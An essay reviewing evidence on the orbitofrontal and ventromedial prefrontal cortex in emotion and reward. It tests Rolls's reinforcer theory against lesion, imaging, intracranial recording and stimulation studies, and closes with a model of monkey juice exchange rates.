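Berlin and colleagues suggest that the anger arises indirectly, from frustration when other people respond badly to the patients' impulsive behaviour. The patients may also be frustrated because they know their behaviour is inappropriate but cannot stop it. This is plausible, but it requires the patients to get angry when they do not get the approval or results they want, which is itself a response to missing rewards. Some part of the brain must still produce that response. It could be the remaining OFC, since 16 of the 23 patients had damage on one side only, but then the missing tissue cannot explain the anger in the way Rolls's theory would suggest.

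The patients' behaviour during reversal raises the same difficulty. After choosing the wrong picture and losing a large sum of play money, they often sighed or winced, and then chose it again. They had noticed the loss and apparently minded it. Berlin and colleagues describe this as a conscious system reacting when an unconscious one fails to change the choice. That explanation may be right, but it places the deficit in learning rather than emotion. By Rolls's definition, the wince is a sign of an emotion, since a punisher has just produced it. The patients lack the ability to use the loss to guide their next choice.

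Berlin and colleagues also report that, across patients and healthy participants combined, people who did worse at reversal had higher total scores for emotion. Because patients differed from healthy people on both measures, this correlation could appear even if reversal and emotion were unrelated among the patients. A better test would be to record patients' facial expressions, heart rates and reported feelings each time an expected reward failed to arrive, and to see whether those who reacted least also did worst at reversal.

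### Poor control and lost bodily signals

Another view is that the ventromedial cortex normally restrains emotional responses that begin elsewhere, particularly in the amygdala, so damage would release them. Motzkin, Philippi and colleagues, in *Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Is Critical for the Regulation of Amygdala Activity in Humans*, explain that this account predicts a more active amygdala and more negative emotion after damage, and they conclude that the region is critical for regulating the amygdala. This account explains the outbursts of anger better than Rolls's does, and it could explain why patients with cingulate damage cry more easily. But weaker restraint should not make people less expressive during happy films or reduce their sweating at emotional pictures. The same review of ventromedial damage also mentions suggestions that such lesions may protect against depression, which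 do not fit easily with this account.

According to the neurologist Antonio Damasio's *somatic marker hypothesis*, bodily signals that reflect past emotional experience help people choose between options, and people need the ventromedial cortex to use these signals. A patient with damage there might then know that a choice is bad without feeling any urge to avoid it. This matches the patients' weak skin responses and the observation that they can describe the right course of action yet fail to take it.

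*The ventro-medial prefrontal cortex* describes an experiment in which Hilz and colleagues showed people pleasant pictures. Healthy people's hearts slowed. Patients with damage on the left showed no significant change, but in patients with damage on the right, heart rate and blood pressure rose. Some patients therefore have an abnormal bodily response rather than none. The patients who winced and then repeated their mistake also had a bodily response, so they cannot have lost all such signals, though they may have lost the ability to use them.

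Rolls and Damasio both say that patients fail to let past rewards and punishments guide what they do next, but they disagree about whether this guidance has to involve signals from the body. Neither theory explains the extra anger without a further assumption. Hiser and Koenigs (2018), in *The Multifaceted Role of the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex in Emotion, Decision Making*, doubt that a single function will be enough, because they argue that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex contributes to at least three kinds of function through its connections with different networks. If so, a lesion of ordinary size could disturb several functions at once, and patients would vary according to which connections they had lost.

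### Misreading other people

The patients may behave badly because they misunderstand the people around them. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* reports that 20 patients with ventromedial damage were worse than 23 healthy people at interpreting nonverbal expressions of emotion, while nine patients with damage higher on the side of the frontal lobe were not. In *Are You Upset?*, Tsuchida and Fellows (2012) assign separate roles to the OFC and the lateral prefrontal cortex in detecting that a face shows emotion and in telling one emotion from another.

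Rolls can accept much of this, because he counts a smile or an angry voice as a reinforcer. A patient who cannot tell that someone is annoyed is missing a punisher, and so will not change their behavior. But the surgical patients show that misreading others is not enough to cause the wider problems. Those with OFC damage on one side were as poor at recognizing emotion in voices as those with damage on both, yet their relatives reported few social difficulties. Three patients with left cingulate damage recognized emotion in voices well but said that their own emotions had changed markedly. Recognizing emotion in others and feeling it oneself therefore seem to depend on partly different tissue.

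Scheffer and colleagues found no evidence that ventromedial damage makes people less willing to try to understand others' feelings. They tested 13 patients with ventromedial damage, 13 with damage elsewhere and 16 healthy people. On each of 40 trials, participants chose between two decks of cards before seeing a photograph of a child refugee. If they chose one deck, they had to describe what the child felt, and if they chose the other, how the child looked. The ventromedial patients chose the feelings deck 47% of the time, compared with 44% and 37% in the other groups. In a second task, participants could report either their own reaction to a picture or another person's, and the ventromedial patients again avoided empathy no more than the other groups did.

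With groups this small, the experiment could have detected only a large difference. Scheffer and colleagues did not check whether these patients were poor at empathy, and they note that such patients often do well on structured tasks despite struggling in everyday life. An earlier experiment they describe more closely resembled an ordinary encounter. Participants overheard a stranger talking about a personal tragedy and then played a game in which they divided money. Other participants gave more to a partner they believed was suffering, but the patients with ventromedial damage did not. These patients may have failed to recognise the distress, or recognised it and not been moved to help.

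## Are rewards and punishers coded in different parts of the orbitofrontal cortex?

According to Rolls, areas 11 and 13 of the human orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) represent rewards, while area 12 represents punishers and expected rewards that do not arrive. Brain imaging supports a rough version of this division. But single neurons in monkeys are less clearly separated, and electrode recordings in patients have shown reward signals where Rolls would expect punishers. Some of the activity attributed to punishment may also reflect a change of behaviour. Rolls's theory of emotion could still hold without the division.

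### Winning and losing money

Rolls's group published an experiment in 2001 in which nine people gambled with imaginary pounds in a scanner. On each trial, the player chose one of two abstract patterns. The better pattern won £80 to £250 on 70% of trials and lost £10 to £60 on the rest. The worse one won £30 to £60 on 40% of trials and lost £250 to £600 on the rest. Once a player was choosing well, the patterns swapped roles, which happened about 15 times in half an hour.

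In every player, part of the medial OFC was more active after a win on the better pattern than after a large loss that followed a swap. A more lateral part showed the opposite. The researchers also ranked all the outcomes on one scale, from a £600 loss to a £250 win, and looked for areas where activity varied with the outcome from trial to trial. Medial activity rose with the size of a win and fell with the size of a loss, and this effect was significant in six of the nine players. Lateral activity did the reverse in eight of the nine.

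The medial result is more secure than the lateral one. It also appeared when the researchers compared wins with small losses on the better pattern, and those losses gave the player no good reason to switch. The lateral result depended on large losses, which only the worse pattern produced, so each large loss was both a punishment and a signal to switch. Small losses on the better pattern instead produced extra activity higher up on the side of the frontal lobe.

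Another problem is the location of the lateral site, which the group labelled as areas 10 and 11, near the front of the brain. Rolls later cited the experiment as evidence about area 12, but he classes area 11 as medial.

### Larger samples and other punishers

Kringelbach and Rolls (2004), in *The functional neuroanatomy of the human orbitofrontal cortex*, pooled the results of many imaging studies (87, according to *A Framework for Understanding the Emerging Role of Corticolimbic-Ventral Striatal Networks*). Activity related to reward value tended to lie nearer the midline than activity related to punishers. Activity related to taste and pain also tended to lie further back than activity related to abstract reinforcers such as money. This may be why the activity related to losses in the gambling experiment was so far forward.

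Kringelbach and Rolls also give a reason to trust the medial locations more than the lateral ones. To average people's scans, researchers fit each brain to a standard template, but the folds of the OFC differ from person to person. A large stretch of the groove nearest the midline falls in the same place in over 90% of people. The lateral groove has no such stretch, and only a small area of it lines up in even 75% of people.

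Much larger samples have since shown the same pattern for missing rewards. Rolls describes a task in which adolescents could win ten points, two points or nothing, with sweets as the prize for the younger group. In 1,140 participants at age 19 and an overlapping group of 1,877 at age 14, medial activity rose with the size of the win, while lateral activity rose as the win shrank to nothing. The difference at age 19 had a p-value of around 10⁻⁵⁰, but in samples this big even a slight difference can produce a very small p-value. The comparison also involved no losses, so it provides little evidence about punishers.

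The best evidence about punishers comes from *Common Neural Mechanisms Underlying Reversal Learning by Reward and Punishment*. In one condition, participants received a mild electric shock after an error, and in the other they received nothing. They could tell equally well from either outcome that their choice was wrong, yet the right lateral OFC was more active after the shock, so the need to switch cannot easily explain the difference. But a shock is also more arousing than nothing, and the rewards in the experiment were too small to produce a significant effect, so an equally intense reward might have activated the same area.

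For flavours, the evidence is mixed. *Flavor pleasantness processing in the ventral emotion network* reports that activity increased with pleasantness in the right medial OFC and with unpleasantness in the right lateral OFC. It also describes a 2014 meta-analysis by Hayes and colleagues, who found that pleasant and unpleasant tastes and smells activated largely overlapping parts of the OFC. However, the left lateral OFC responded more to the pleasant ones, which is the opposite of what Rolls's division predicts.

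*Appetitive and Aversive Goal Values Are Encoded in the Medial Orbitofrontal Cortex* concludes that the medial OFC encodes the value of both attractive and unpleasant options, at least while people are deciding. The gambling experiment's data are compatible with this, because medial activity fell further the more a player lost, and so carried information about losses as well as wins.

### Mixed neurons

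Two regions can differ on a scan even if each contains both reward and punisher neurons. The scans in the gambling experiment measured blocks of tissue 3 by 3 by 5 mm, each containing a vast number of cells. If 60% of the value neurons in one area responded more to rewards than to punishers, and 40% of those in another did, the scans could show a "reward area" and a "punisher area". Kringelbach and Rolls themselves warn that imaging may miss small populations of neurons with different responses.

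Recordings from monkeys suggest that neurons responding to rewards and punishments are intermixed in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), and that some neurons respond to both. Thorpe and colleagues found some neurons that preferred the signal for juice and a smaller number that preferred the signal for salt water, and their non-reward neurons were not clustered together. *The Orbitofrontal Cortex Underlies Consolidation of Pavlovian Anticipatory Arousal Responses* describes another experiment, in which three pictures predicted a large drink, a small drink or a puff of air to the monkey's face. Some OFC neurons responded both to pictures that predicted a drink and to the one that predicted the air puff.

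Gueguen, Lopez-Persem and colleagues (2021), in *Anatomical dissociation of intracerebral signals for reward and punishment prediction errors*, examined this question more directly in people. They recorded from electrodes that surgeons had implanted in 20 patients with epilepsy to find the source of their seizures. The patients chose between paired images. With some pairs they could win €1 or nothing, and with others they could lose €1 or nothing. The better image in each pair gave the better outcome three times in four. The researchers fitted a learning model to each patient's choices to estimate each trial's *prediction error*, the difference between the outcome and what the patient expected. They then compared these errors with fast electrical activity, which tends to rise and fall with the firing of nearby neurons.

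Lateral OFC activity rose with unexpected wins, whereas Rolls's account predicts that it should rise when a reward fails to arrive or when money is lost. It also followed prediction errors about winning more closely than those about losing. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex showed the same pattern. Prediction errors about losing had a stronger effect in the front of the insula and in the upper side of the frontal lobe.

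Combrisson, Basanisi and colleagues (2024), in *Neural interactions in the human frontal cortex dissociate reward and punishment learning*, analysed data from 16 of these patients with a measure that detects any statistical relation, linear or not. The lateral OFC carried about as much information about losing as about winning. But comparisons between pairs of recording sites showed that the information it shared with the ventromedial cortex concerned rewards and not losses. The two papers are not independent evidence, because they use the same patients. Both also assigned electrodes to regions with a brain atlas rather than by area number, so their "lateral OFC" may include tissue that Rolls calls medial.

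### Punishment or a change of behaviour?

Some of the evidence that Rolls cites fits a different account, in which the lateral OFC helps people stop what they are doing. In one task, 1,709 participants pressed a button indicated by an arrow, but on some trials a second arrow was the signal to stop. A region that included the lateral OFC was more active when they managed to stop than when they failed. If this region coded punishers, it should have responded more to the failures. Rolls reasonably takes the result as evidence that the region signals a need to change behaviour, but such a signal need not be unpleasant.

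Others think that area 12 and neighbouring areas link each outcome to the choice that produced it. There is evidence that lateral OFC damage impairs this ability in people, and Rolls takes it as support for his view that the region learns which stimuli lead to reward and which do not. But to learn this, the region would have to process rewards as well as punishers.

Lesion studies in monkeys also distinguish parts of the OFC by how they use value rather than by whether the value is good or bad. Murray and colleagues linked area 13 to updating a food's value and area 11 to using that value to choose. *A Framework for Understanding the Emerging Role of Corticolimbic-Ventral Striatal Networks* adds that monkeys with medial OFC lesions are worse at picking the best of several options. In the laboratories that made such lesions, "medial" usually means area 14. Other lesion work links area 14 to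 *extinction*, which means giving up a response that no longer brings a reward. Although extinction is a reaction to missing rewards, area 14 is on the opposite side of the OFC from area 12.

Rolls can reply that he counts area 14 as ventromedial prefrontal cortex, not OFC. Several of these apparent conflicts arise because researchers label the areas differently. The *Framework* review cites the monkey lesions alongside Kringelbach and Rolls's meta-analysis, as if both concerned the same "medial OFC". Researchers who say that monkeys need the lateral OFC to value food usually mean areas 11 and 13, so they agree with Rolls.

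Kringelbach and Rolls trace the confusion over area numbers to the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann. In 1909 he gave the inner part of the orbital surface the number 11 in humans but 12 in monkeys. He used the number 47 only in humans, and anatomists now often call the human lateral region 47/12. Rolls has also changed how he groups the areas. He once placed area 11 with area 12 on the outer curve of the frontal lobe and described the OFC taste neurons as lateral, so under his older grouping the lateral OFC contains some of the best-studied reward neurons in the brain.

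Some conflicts remain even when regions are identified by area number. For example, results from the stopping task still fit a signal for changing behaviour better than a signal for punishment. *Cortico-Striatal-Thalamic Loop Circuits of the Orbitofrontal Cortex* notes that the medial and lateral parts differ greatly in their anatomical connections. This is good evidence that the two parts do different things, but not that one handles good outcomes and the other bad ones.

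### Depression

Rolls uses the division to explain depression, proposing that the lateral OFC responds too strongly to missing rewards and the medial OFC too weakly to rewards. He also suggests that signals exchanged with language areas could keep non-reward neurons active for longer, in the form of sad rumination.

Most of his evidence comes from *functional connectivity*, which is how closely activity in two brain regions rises and falls together while a person rests in the scanner.

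| Participants | Lateral OFC (area 12) | Medial OFC (areas 11 and 13) |
|---|---|---|
| 421 patients, 488 controls | higher connectivity with the precuneus, angular gyrus and temporal visual cortex | lower connectivity with memory areas of the temporal lobe |
| 282 patients (125 unmedicated), 254 controls | higher connectivity with the precuneus in unmedicated patients | not the focus |
| 336 patients, 350 controls | higher connectivity with the posterior cingulate cortex | not the focus |
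| 1,017 people from the general population | connectivity correlated with depressive symptoms | not the focus |
| adolescents in the points task with high depression scores | stronger response to winning nothing | less sensitive to the size of the win |

These samples are large for brain imaging, but some may overlap. *Functional connectivity of the right inferior frontal gyrus and orbitofrontal cortex* also compares 125 unmedicated patients with 254 controls, the same numbers as in the second row. Lateral connectivity was closer to normal in medicated patients than in unmedicated ones, but these were different people, so the drugs may not be the reason.

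Some findings do not match the proposed pattern. In depressed patients, the amygdala had lower connectivity with both the lateral and medial OFC. The right inferior frontal gyrus, which helps stop actions, had higher connectivity with both. In a separate study, people with more depressive problems tended to have smaller volumes or surface areas in both parts of the OFC.

Even a perfect match would be weak evidence that area 12 codes punishers. Participants receive no rewards or punishers during a resting scan, and two regions can become more closely coupled without either becoming more active. Rolls interprets the link between the lateral OFC and the precuneus, a region involved in the sense of self, as a cause of low self-esteem, but this assumes that the lateral OFC signals bad outcomes, which is the point at issue. A region that handles switching or credit assignment could also work differently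 in people who ruminate, sleep badly and find it hard to act. Reports that magnetic stimulation of the right lateral OFC helps many depressed patients suggest that the region matters in depression, but they don't show what it codes.

The adolescent data are more relevant because they measure responses to actual outcomes. But depression could have changed how much the participants cared about the points, and therefore the response of any region that codes value.

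### Does the theory need separate regions?

Rolls's theory of emotion requires the brain to distinguish rewards, punishers and missing rewards, because each is supposed to produce a different emotion. Separate neurons can do this as well as separate regions can. Rolls already relies on separate neurons, since he places the coding of both punishers and missing rewards in the lateral OFC but expects a threat to produce fear and a missing reward to produce frustration or sadness. He points out that the neurons that respond to missing rewards do not respond to a signal that salt water is coming, and that other OFC neurons respond to expected punishers.

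Some mixing might even be expected, because the brain has to compare the expected reward with the actual outcome to detect that a reward is missing. Neurons that respond to missing rewards therefore need input from neurons that signal rewards. That input could come from farther away, but short connections within the same patch of cortex would work just as well.

If the division between reward and punisher areas were wrong, Rolls would lose his account of depression and his explanation of why monkeys without areas 11 and 13 can still learn reversals. He could keep his definition of emotion and most of his evidence that the OFC represents value.

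## Does orbitofrontal activity follow how pleasant something feels?

When people in a scanner rate tastes, smells or touches, activity in their medial OFC rises with how pleasant they say the stimulus is. Activity in earlier sensory regions follows its intensity instead. Words shown on a screen can change both the rating and the OFC activity while the smell stays the same. These findings are the closest link between the value signals in monkeys and human feeling, but people might use this activity to judge pleasantness rather than to feel it. Direct electrical stimulation of the OFC has no noticeable effect at most sites, and at the others it mostly makes patients smell or taste something.

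### Pleasantness and intensity

Rolls describes the relation as linear, so each extra point of rated pleasantness goes with about the same rise in medial OFC activity. He cites experiments on odours, flavours, pleasant touch, money and amphetamine. Rolls and Grabenhorst also include temperature and food texture among the rewards the OFC represents.

Grabenhorst and Rolls (2008), in *Selective attention to affective value alters how the brain processes taste stimuli*, scanned six men and six women while they tasted a savoury solution of monosodium glutamate. Activity in the medial OFC correlated with pleasantness (r = 0.94) but not significantly with intensity. Activity in the insular taste cortex correlated with intensity (r = 0.91) but not with pleasantness. The correlation with pleasantness came from trials that all used the same strength of solution, so differences in the solution cannot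 explain it. The correlation with intensity came from trials that used two strengths.

These correlations are between averages. Grabenhorst and Rolls sorted each person's trials into bands a quarter of a rating point wide, averaged the brain signal within each band, and then averaged across people. This left ten data points for pleasantness, with most of the noise averaged out. They also drew the graphs for brain locations where they had already found a significant correlation, which tends to make the relation look stronger than it is. The result is good evidence that activity in the two regions follows different things, but it does not show that a scan could be used to tell how much one person is enjoying one mouthful.

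Electrodes inside the brain measure its activity more directly. In *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making*, epilepsy patients stated how much they valued various snacks in an auction. Fast electrical activity in the OFC rose with the stated value, but so did activity at many other sites in and beneath the cortex.

### Cheddar cheese or body odour

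de Araujo, Rolls and colleagues (2005), in *Cognitive Modulation of Olfactory Processing*, used isovaleric acid, which contributes to the smell of both strong cheese and sweat, and mixed it with a little cheddar flavouring. Twelve men smelled it for eight seconds at a time while a screen showed either "cheddar cheese" or "body odour". On other trials the same labels came with clean air. The men also smelled a flowery odour and an unpleasant one, each with a single label. After each trial they rated pleasantness and then intensity, from −2 to +2.

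| Stimulus | Label | Mean pleasantness | Mean intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test odour | cheddar cheese | −0.10 | 0.55 |
| Test odour | body odour | −0.86 | 0.64 |
| Clean air | cheddar cheese | 0.02 | −0.38 |
| Clean air | body odour | −0.40 | −0.31 |
| Alpha-ionone | flowers | 0.32 | −0.10 |
| Octanol | burned plastic | −0.49 | 0.20 |

Changing the label shifted the test odour's pleasantness by 0.76 points, almost as much as the 0.81-point difference between flowers and burned plastic. The label change had no significant effect on intensity.

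The medial OFC, where it meets the front of the anterior cingulate cortex, responded more to the test odour when it was labelled "cheddar cheese" than when it was labelled "body odour". Activity in this area and in the amygdala also correlated with the pleasantness ratings. No region was consistently more active with the "body odour" label. Parts of the lateral OFC were more active with that label in seven of the 12 men, but not always in the same place. This is at best weak support for Rolls's view that the lateral OFC represents punishers.

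With clean air, the label still changed the men's pleasantness ratings by 0.42 points, more than half its effect with the real odour. Activity in the medial OFC and cingulate again followed the ratings, but amygdala activity did not. The men may have imagined a smell, or the words may have affected these regions without their imagining one. De Araujo and colleagues accept either explanation, since their main claim is that words can influence regions that respond to odours.

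People probably did not sniff harder when the odour was labelled cheese than when it was labelled body odour, which would have been a simpler explanation for the result. The researchers measured breathing in 11 people outside the scanner and found that the label did not affect how they inhaled during the first two seconds. Stronger sniffing should also have made the odour seem more intense, but the cheese label did not have this effect.

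de Araujo and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment by McClure and colleagues on Coca-Cola and Pepsi. There, pictures of the cans affected the hippocampus and the upper side of the frontal lobe rather than regions closely tied to flavour. But McClure's group could not image the medial OFC, so the experiment does not show that the brand had no effect there.

### A "rich and delicious taste"

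Grabenhorst, Rolls and Bilderbeck (2008), in *How cognition modulates affective responses to taste and flavor*, tested how word labels change affective responses to savoury tastes. On some trials the screen described the solution as "rich and delicious taste", and on others as "monosodium glutamate". These trials came from the same scanning sessions as the glutamate experiment above, so the two papers are not independent.

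The label changed the response to the same taste in parts of the OFC where activity followed pleasantness. It also changed responses in two areas that receive input from the OFC: the ventral striatum and the pregenual cingulate cortex (the part of the anterior cingulate in front of the bend in the fibres that join the two hemispheres). It did not change responses in the insular taste cortex, where activity followed intensity. This fits Rolls's tiers well, because the label affected the response at the stage where value appears but not at the stage before.

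The evidence for such a boundary is weaker for smell. In the cheese experiment, the area where activity followed pleasantness extended from the amygdala to the edge of the primary olfactory regions, and de Araujo and colleagues could not rule out an effect of the labels there. The taste experiment also does not show whether the appealing description raised the solution's value or the chemical name lowered it.

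### How words and instructions could change the response

Rolls and his colleagues attribute the label effects to *biased competition*. Neurons that represent different stimuli inhibit one another, so the most active ones tend to suppress the rest. A region that has processed the word "cheese" sends a signal back to the OFC, favouring neurons that respond to pleasant food smells. This signal is too weak to produce a strong response alone, but it can determine which neurons suppress the others when an odour is ambiguous.

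Attention could work in a similar way. Five seconds before each taste of the same glutamate solution, Grabenhorst and Rolls instructed people to remember and rate either its pleasantness or its intensity. The medial OFC and pregenual cingulate responded more when people attended to pleasantness, and the insula responded more when they attended to intensity. A later paper, *Chemosensory learning in the cortex*, refers to a *biased activation* theory of attention, in which a top-down signal strengthens one whole pathway relative to another, and the two need not inhibit each other directly.

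The scans show that the response differs with the word or instruction. This is consistent with both mechanisms but does not test them, because the scans do not show where the biasing signal starts or how it acts on single neurons. Recording from the OFC and the suspected source at the same time could show whether activity in the source changes first.

### From rating to feeling

People who have just read the label "body odour" may rate a smell as unpleasant because it feels unpleasant, or because they know what answer is expected. The steady intensity ratings do not rule out the second explanation, since someone going along with the label would have no reason to rate the smell as stronger. The clean-air trials make that explanation more plausible, because the men rated the air as less pleasant when only the label had changed.

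De Araujo and colleagues reply that the labels changed activity in regions that also respond to pleasant odours, so the men probably perceived the smell differently. But a region that helps people judge pleasantness would also respond to pleasant odours. De Araujo and colleagues cite a study by Zatorre and colleagues that found more OFC activity when people judged how pleasant odours were than when they judged how intense they were. They themselves suggest that the medial OFC and cingulate may be "relatively close to the affective ratings being given", since activity there followed the ratings even when there was no odour.

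The attention experiment raises the same problem. If medial OFC activity makes a taste pleasant, glutamate should have tasted more pleasant, or at least more vivid, when attending to its pleasantness increased that activity. The experiment couldn't test this because on each trial people rated only the quality they had been told to attend to. The extra activity may have come from preparing to give the rating.

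Preparing to report how pleasant a food is cannot explain all value signals in the OFC. The monkeys in the satiety experiments never rated anything, yet their neurons stopped responding to a food as they came to reject it. Human OFC activity therefore probably also reflects value when people aren't asked to rate a food. But the monkeys could not say what they felt, so the recordings cannot show whether the value signal is itself a feeling or only contributes to one. Researchers could at least separate value from the act of rating by scanning people while they taste labelled foods without expecting any questions, then testing which food they choose.

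The link between medial OFC activity and feeling good may also be less general than the taste and smell experiments suggest. *Human orbitofrontal neural activity* (2026) reports recordings from people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A slower rhythm in the front, inner part of the OFC was stronger when their symptoms were more severe, and stimulating the ventral basal ganglia reduced both the symptoms and the rhythm. These results do not contradict the scan results outright, because the strength of a rhythm is a different measure from the blood-oxygen signal. But they do mean that greater activity in the medial OFC cannot be taken as a sign of pleasure unless the kind of activity is known.

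Rolls (2009), in *Functional neuroimaging of umami taste*, writes that the effects of words and attention on the OFC contribute to "the pleasantness and appetitive value of umami". Imaging cannot establish this causal claim. Elsewhere, Rolls more carefully places the OFC "at least on the route" to conscious feelings of emotion, so the feeling itself could depend on a later region.

### Stimulating the human OFC

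In epilepsy patients who already have electrodes implanted, doctors can also pass a small current between two neighbouring contacts and ask whether the patient notices anything. For comparison, they sometimes follow the same procedure with the current off.

Fox and colleagues (2018), in *Changes in subjective experience elicited by direct stimulation*, stimulated 172 OFC sites a total of 272 times in 22 patients. None of the patients had seizures that began in the OFC. The patients reported smells, tastes, bodily sensations and emotions, most of them neutral or unpleasant. Some felt sadness or anger. The effects came mainly from the middle and back of the OFC, and stimulating the most anterior sites produced none.

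Raccah, Block and Fox report in *Does the Prefrontal Cortex Play an Essential Role in Consciousness?* that stimulation never had any effect at 83% of the electrodes in that study, which leaves about 29 sites where it did. In the brain's primary sensory regions, stimulation can produce an effect at up to 67% of sites. Patients almost never report anything when the current is off, so the experiences they reported during stimulation were probably real.

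The same research group then varied the current in 18 patients with electrodes in the OFC, insula or anterior cingulate (Yih, Beam and colleagues, 2019, *Intensity of affective experience is modulated by magnitude of intracranial electrical stimulation*). One patient felt slight anger at 5 milliamps in the right OFC, and became very upset and cried at 7. Another, stimulated in the left OFC, smelled something bad and rated it 10%, 20%, 40% and then 60% distasteful as the pulses became more frequent. A stronger current always went with a stronger experience. This is better evidence of cause than any scan, although the analysis included only sites where stimulation had produced an experience.

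Even so, three-quarters of the experiences evoked by stimulating the OFC were smells or tastes, and only about half were unpleasant. Yih and colleagues counted every smell and taste as "affective", including a dull salty taste. By a stricter standard, the evidence that the OFC produces emotion comes from only a few patients. Aron (2026) argues in *Mapping emotion with cortical electrical stimulations* that inconsistent definitions and methods have kept researchers from combining such findings. Pantis, Lyu and colleagues note in *Mapping the Effects of Intracranial Electrical Stimulation of the Human Orbitofrontal Cortex* that several earlier reports have not been replicated.

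The smells produced by stimulation vary between studies. In *Electrical stimulation of the medial orbitofrontal cortex in humans* (Bérard et al., 2020), five of eight patients reported smells such as lemon or coffee. The paper describes these as pleasant, but the patients did not say whether they liked them. Raising the current changed which smell three of the five reported, and none said that it became stronger. Stimulation seems to have affected the smell's identity more than its value, which would make sense in a region where many neurons code identity.

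Current could also have spread to the olfactory bulb or tract, which lie just beneath the inner part of the OFC. *Future therapeutic strategies for olfactory disorders* describes a study by Kumar and colleagues in which 11 of 16 children smelled something, usually unpleasant, but only when the current was near the bulb or tract. For this reason, Yih and colleagues excluded smells evoked by surface electrodes along the midline. Stimulating areas outside the OFC can also produce smells. *Stimulating and Recording Brain Signals in an Olfactory Context* reports that stimulating the amygdala made one patient smell spinach, and stimulating the temporal pole made another smell something unpleasant.

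Effects on mood bear more directly on Rolls's theory. In a study described by Raccah and colleagues, Rao and colleagues found that stimulating the lateral OFC improved mood in patients with moderate to severe depression, while stimulating the medial OFC had no significant effect. Neuroscience News' *Effective New Target for Mood Boosting Brain Stimulation Found* reports that patients without mood symptoms did not improve. Rolls places many of the effective sites in areas 13 and 11, which he calls medial, and concludes that stimulation activated the reward region. He also suggests that magnetic stimulation of the lateral OFC helps in depression by disrupting a region that signals missing rewards. Since nobody knows whether electrical stimulation mainly excites or inhibits neurons, he could explain improved mood after stimulation of either region.

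That uncertainty also limits what we can conclude from the silent sites. Neurons for different foods, for value and for identity lie close together in the OFC, and a current that drives them all at once may not resemble any natural signal. A fairer test of Rolls's view would be to stimulate the OFC while the patient tastes something and see whether the taste changes in pleasantness but not in intensity. Existing studies mostly examined what stimulation added to experience. Raccah and colleagues found no clear relation between the effects of stimulation and what was happening around the patient.

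Studies using magnetic stimulation from outside the skull have so far provided more evidence about choice than about pleasure. In *Targeted Stimulation of an Orbitofrontal Network Disrupts Decisions*, Wang, Howard and colleagues (2020) used it to disrupt decisions based on outcomes that people had to infer, but not decisions based on outcomes they had experienced. This supports a causal role for an orbitofrontal network in inferring outcomes, but does not show that the network affects how pleasant those outcomes feel.

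### What labels mean for inborn rewards

The label experiments show that Rolls's list of inborn reinforcers cannot predict a stimulus's value from its physical properties alone. The same odour was almost neutral when labelled as cheese and clearly unpleasant when labelled as body odour, so its value depended partly on what the men thought it was.

Rolls's theory can accommodate this. He accepts that "very complex cognitive processing may be required" to work out whether an event is rewarding, and that remembering a reward can produce an emotion just as the reward itself can. The words "body odour" could also be a learned punisher, after years of being associated with the smell. In the simplest version of that idea, the words would lower every rating by the same amount, but they lowered the odour's rating by 0.76 points and clean air's by only 0.42. If that difference is reliable, the words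 also changed how the men interpreted the odour. Alternatively, people may be reluctant to give an extreme rating to odourless air.

Either way, the theory needs to explain how the brain identifies a stimulus before or while assigning it a value. Genes might make the smell of a stranger's sweat unpleasant, but the brain still has to identify the smell as sweat or cheese. According to Rolls, the signal that carries the meaning of the word comes from outside the OFC. His definition of emotion still holds, since the smell is a reward or a punisher once the person has interpreted it, but the list of inborn reinforcers explains less of what people feel.

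The size of the reduction depends on how much a label can change an odour's value, and isovaleric acid is unusually easy to relabel because both of its labels are believable. The flowery and burned-plastic odours each had only one label, so the experiment cannot show whether calling octanol, the burned-plastic odour, "flowers" would have made it pleasant.

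## Does the brain convert all rewards into one currency, or is the signal even about value?

The OFC and the neighbouring ventromedial prefrontal cortex encode the value of particular rewards, the value of whatever the animal chooses, and much information about the task besides value. The reinforcer theory depends most on the signals for particular rewards, because Rolls holds that each primary reinforcer produces its own emotional state. If the OFC converted every reward into a single number, the differences between these states would have to come from elsewhere, such as the sensory regions of Tier 1.

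### A common scale or a common currency

Rolls therefore says that the OFC represents each specific reward on the same scale, "with no conversion to a common currency". On a common scale, a very pleasant taste and a very pleasant touch make different neurons fire about equally fast. In a common currency, the same neuron fires for both, so its firing doesn't show which one arrived. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* (Rolls, 2021) gives the example of taste and warmth on the hand, which the OFC represents over the same range.

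In this scheme, rewards must be coded over a similar range, because if one drove its neurons much harder than the others, the animal would always choose it over the rest. Rewards must also be coded separately, so that satiety can lower the value of one food without affecting the others. Grabenhorst and Rolls, in *Value, pleasure and choice in the ventral prefrontal cortex*, assign the choice to a later stage in area 10, further forward, where attractor networks turn graded values into a decision for one option.

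Other researchers do not always draw this distinction. *Representations of Value in the Brain*, for instance, uses "common scale" and "common currency" for the same thing. A paper that reports a common scale may therefore be evidence for or against Rolls's view, depending on whether the same neurons responded to different rewards.

### Reading an exchange rate from choices

The best-known evidence for a single currency comes from an experiment by Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad (2006), in which monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) gives an example. A monkey prefers grape juice to apple juice, but when offered one unit of grape or three of apple, it takes each about half the time. One unit of grape is therefore worth three of apple to this monkey.

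In practice, experimenters estimate the rate from hundreds of choices. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, fit a curve which, without its term for the order of the offers, is

P(choose B) = Φ(a₀ + a₁ ln(q_B / q_A))

Here q_A and q_B are the amounts of the preferred juice A and the other juice B, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. The monkey is indifferent when the expression in brackets is zero, which happens when q_B / q_A equals

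ρ = exp(−a₀ / a₁)

ρ is the exchange rate, and a₁, the steepness of the curve, measures how consistently the monkey chooses. If a₁ is 4 and a₀ is −4.39, ρ is 3. The monkey then takes two units of apple over one of grape about 5% of the time, three units 50% of the time and four units about 87% of the time.

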